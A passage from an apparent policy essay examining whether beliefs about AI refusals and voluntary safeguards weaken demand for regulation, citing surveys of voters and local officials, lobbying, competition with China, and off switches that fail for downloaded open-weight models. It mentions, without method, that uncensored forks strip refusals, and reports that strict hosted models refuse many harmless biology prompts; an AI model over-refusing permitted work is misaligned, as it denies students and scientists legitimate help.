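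This result matters for the link between belief and demand because it includes officials and activists, who might have been expected to recognise the limits of a modest programme. It also doesn't require anyone to be badly misinformed, since a voluntary programme may really reduce the harm somewhat, and people may reasonably decide that a strict law is no longer worthwhile.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's 2017 working paper reported it only when nearly all of them did. Participation among AI companies is far lower. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, but several Chinese developers of leading open-weight models did not, and hobbyists who publish uncensored forks have no company that could sign. If the finding applies to AI, voluntary safeguards would probably do little to reassure voters who know that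 participation is this limited.

A voter who thinks that every AI model refuses dangerous requests would have less reason to support rules, because the whole industry would appear to have acted already. The mistake most likely to weaken support for rules may therefore be about which models refuse, such as assuming that a downloaded model behaves like ChatGPT. Overestimating ChatGPT's refusal rate by a few percentage points would probably matter less.

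No one seems to have repeated this experiment with AI safeguards. The nearest substitute is *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), a randomised experiment on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies. Good news about AI can therefore reduce support for regulation, at least right after people read it. But those messages were about a benefit of AI, and people may react differently to news that a company has controlled a danger.

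### What officials know and say

Officials can write weak rules whatever voters think, so officials' own mistaken beliefs might matter more. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Just over half (52%) felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

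Although these officials felt uninformed, their support for regulating AI grew. The share who thought AI should face government regulation rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The rise coincided with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, a chatbot that refuses some requests, but the researchers can't rule out other causes.

The survey relied on officials' ratings of their own knowledge, and a person can feel well informed while being wrong about what a downloaded model refuses. Also, 57% of the officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Members of Congress or government ministers may know more, or have heard more from companies.

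A legislator can also take a risk seriously while misunderstanding its details. Congressman Andy Ogles misjudged how easily people can get altered AI models, but he said the models frightened him.

The most direct evidence of complacency would be an official saying at a hearing, or writing in reply to a consultation, that existing safeguards made a rule unnecessary. Officials have instead explained the gaps in European and American rules by citing burdens on business and the benefits of innovation. Those explanations cover only a few decisions, and a systematic search of transcripts could find others. Researchers would need to separate officials who claim that safeguards work from those who want to give companies time to develop them, because only the first group is making a claim about what safeguards cover.

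Governments have acted as though they trusted companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) says that much of global AI policy centres on companies' voluntary actions, including promises that the White House secured in 2023, three years before the accord. It scores 16 companies on 30 indicators, using public information up to the end of 2024, and describes itself as the first comprehensive analysis of those promises. Officials may have gone without a full public check because they trusted the companies, or because they mainly wanted something to announce.

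When regulators rely on a company's promises, a correct belief about those promises can also become wrong if the company changes them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company revised in May 2025 in ways that outside observers saw as weakening it. No external body had the power to object or demand a justification. An official who had correctly understood the earlier version could then have overrated the company's commitments.

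The British government announced "huge strides" in safeguards in the same month that its technology minister dismissed an AI bill. The timing alone can't establish that the minister dismissed the bill because of the reported progress.

Differences in priorities may explain more than differences in knowledge. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, but more strongly preferred that governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules. Many senior officials come from this group. They might choose lighter rules than the public would because they value innovation more, even if they know exactly how safeguards fail.

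### Other explanations for weak rules

Lobbying is the most obvious alternative explanation for weak regulation. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* described AI leaders' growing access to the US government while Congress was considering a ten-year halt to enforcing state AI rules. Public complacency is a poor explanation for such proposals, because most of the public rejects them. Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI, yet the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override many state laws.

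Companies can also support weak rules to avoid strong ones. In the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, points out that when OpenAI calls for regulation, it adds qualifiers that exclude the products it already sells. The institute is a prominent critic of the big technology companies, but many Americans share its suspicion. Verasight found that 43% of US adults thought the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. People this suspicious are unlikely to stop demanding laws just because a company promises to act responsibly.

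Lobbying and false reassurance can also work together, since a lobbyist might persuade a legislator by describing how much a company's chatbot refuses. To separate the two, researchers could check whether legislators still oppose a rule after learning how easily people can remove those refusals. If they do, the mistaken belief probably wasn't their main reason.

Competition with China probably explains officials' choices better than the public's. Gallup ran its poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works to strengthen America's position in technology. Vigers and Lall report that 79% of Americans think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. So most people who want the United States to lead also want to keep the rules. An official who disagrees may understand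 safeguards well but judge that falling behind is the greater danger. The same may be true of officials who want more American open-weight models.

Governments may also delay regulation in case companies regulate themselves. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical article in the *Review of Economic Studies*, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A minister might hold back a bill because companies could still solve the problem more cheaply, even without believing that today's safeguards are enough.

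Members of the public may be resigned rather than reassured. In a poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly wouldn't make sure that AI is used appropriately. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% feared that the British government would put its partnerships with big technology companies ahead of the public interest, according to CIR Magazine. People who expect to be ignored may not campaign for a law they want. A government would see that few people were campaigning, but couldn't easily tell whether the rest felt safe or had given up.

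### Rules that miss the unprotected models

Mistaken beliefs may misdirect rules more than they prevent them. People who think of AI as a service that a company runs will ask for rules that bind the company, and those rules may do nothing about a copy of a model that someone runs on their own computer.

The most popular measure in the AI Policy Institute's poll was a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which 86% of voters supported. The question didn't specify how the switch would work, but the institute's report lists the main ways to build one. A government could control access to specialised chips, a company could cut off users or restrict what its model can do, and someone could shut off a data centre's power or network. All of these can work for a hosted model, but none would reliably stop a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, especially one small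 enough to run on a laptop.

Most of the leading systems are still hosted, so the off switch the voters wanted is possible for those systems. But Z.AI has published the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to the leading American models at hacking. Voters who want an off switch for a model like that may not know that they would need a rule that applies before its release.

Other popular rules would suit open-weight models well, even if their supporters are thinking only of chatbots. In the Verasight survey, 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Such a review matters most for open-weight models, because no one can withdraw them afterwards. Voters could get a suitable rule despite their mistaken beliefs, as long as officials didn't exempt open-weight models from it.

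Too little trust in safeguards can also lead to misdirected rules. Someone who has read only about chatbots failing might demand that companies block more questions about biology. But the strictest hosted models already refuse nearly all hazardous biology prompts, along with many harmless ones. Stricter filters would mostly inconvenience students and scientists, and wouldn't affect anyone using an uncensored copy of an open model.
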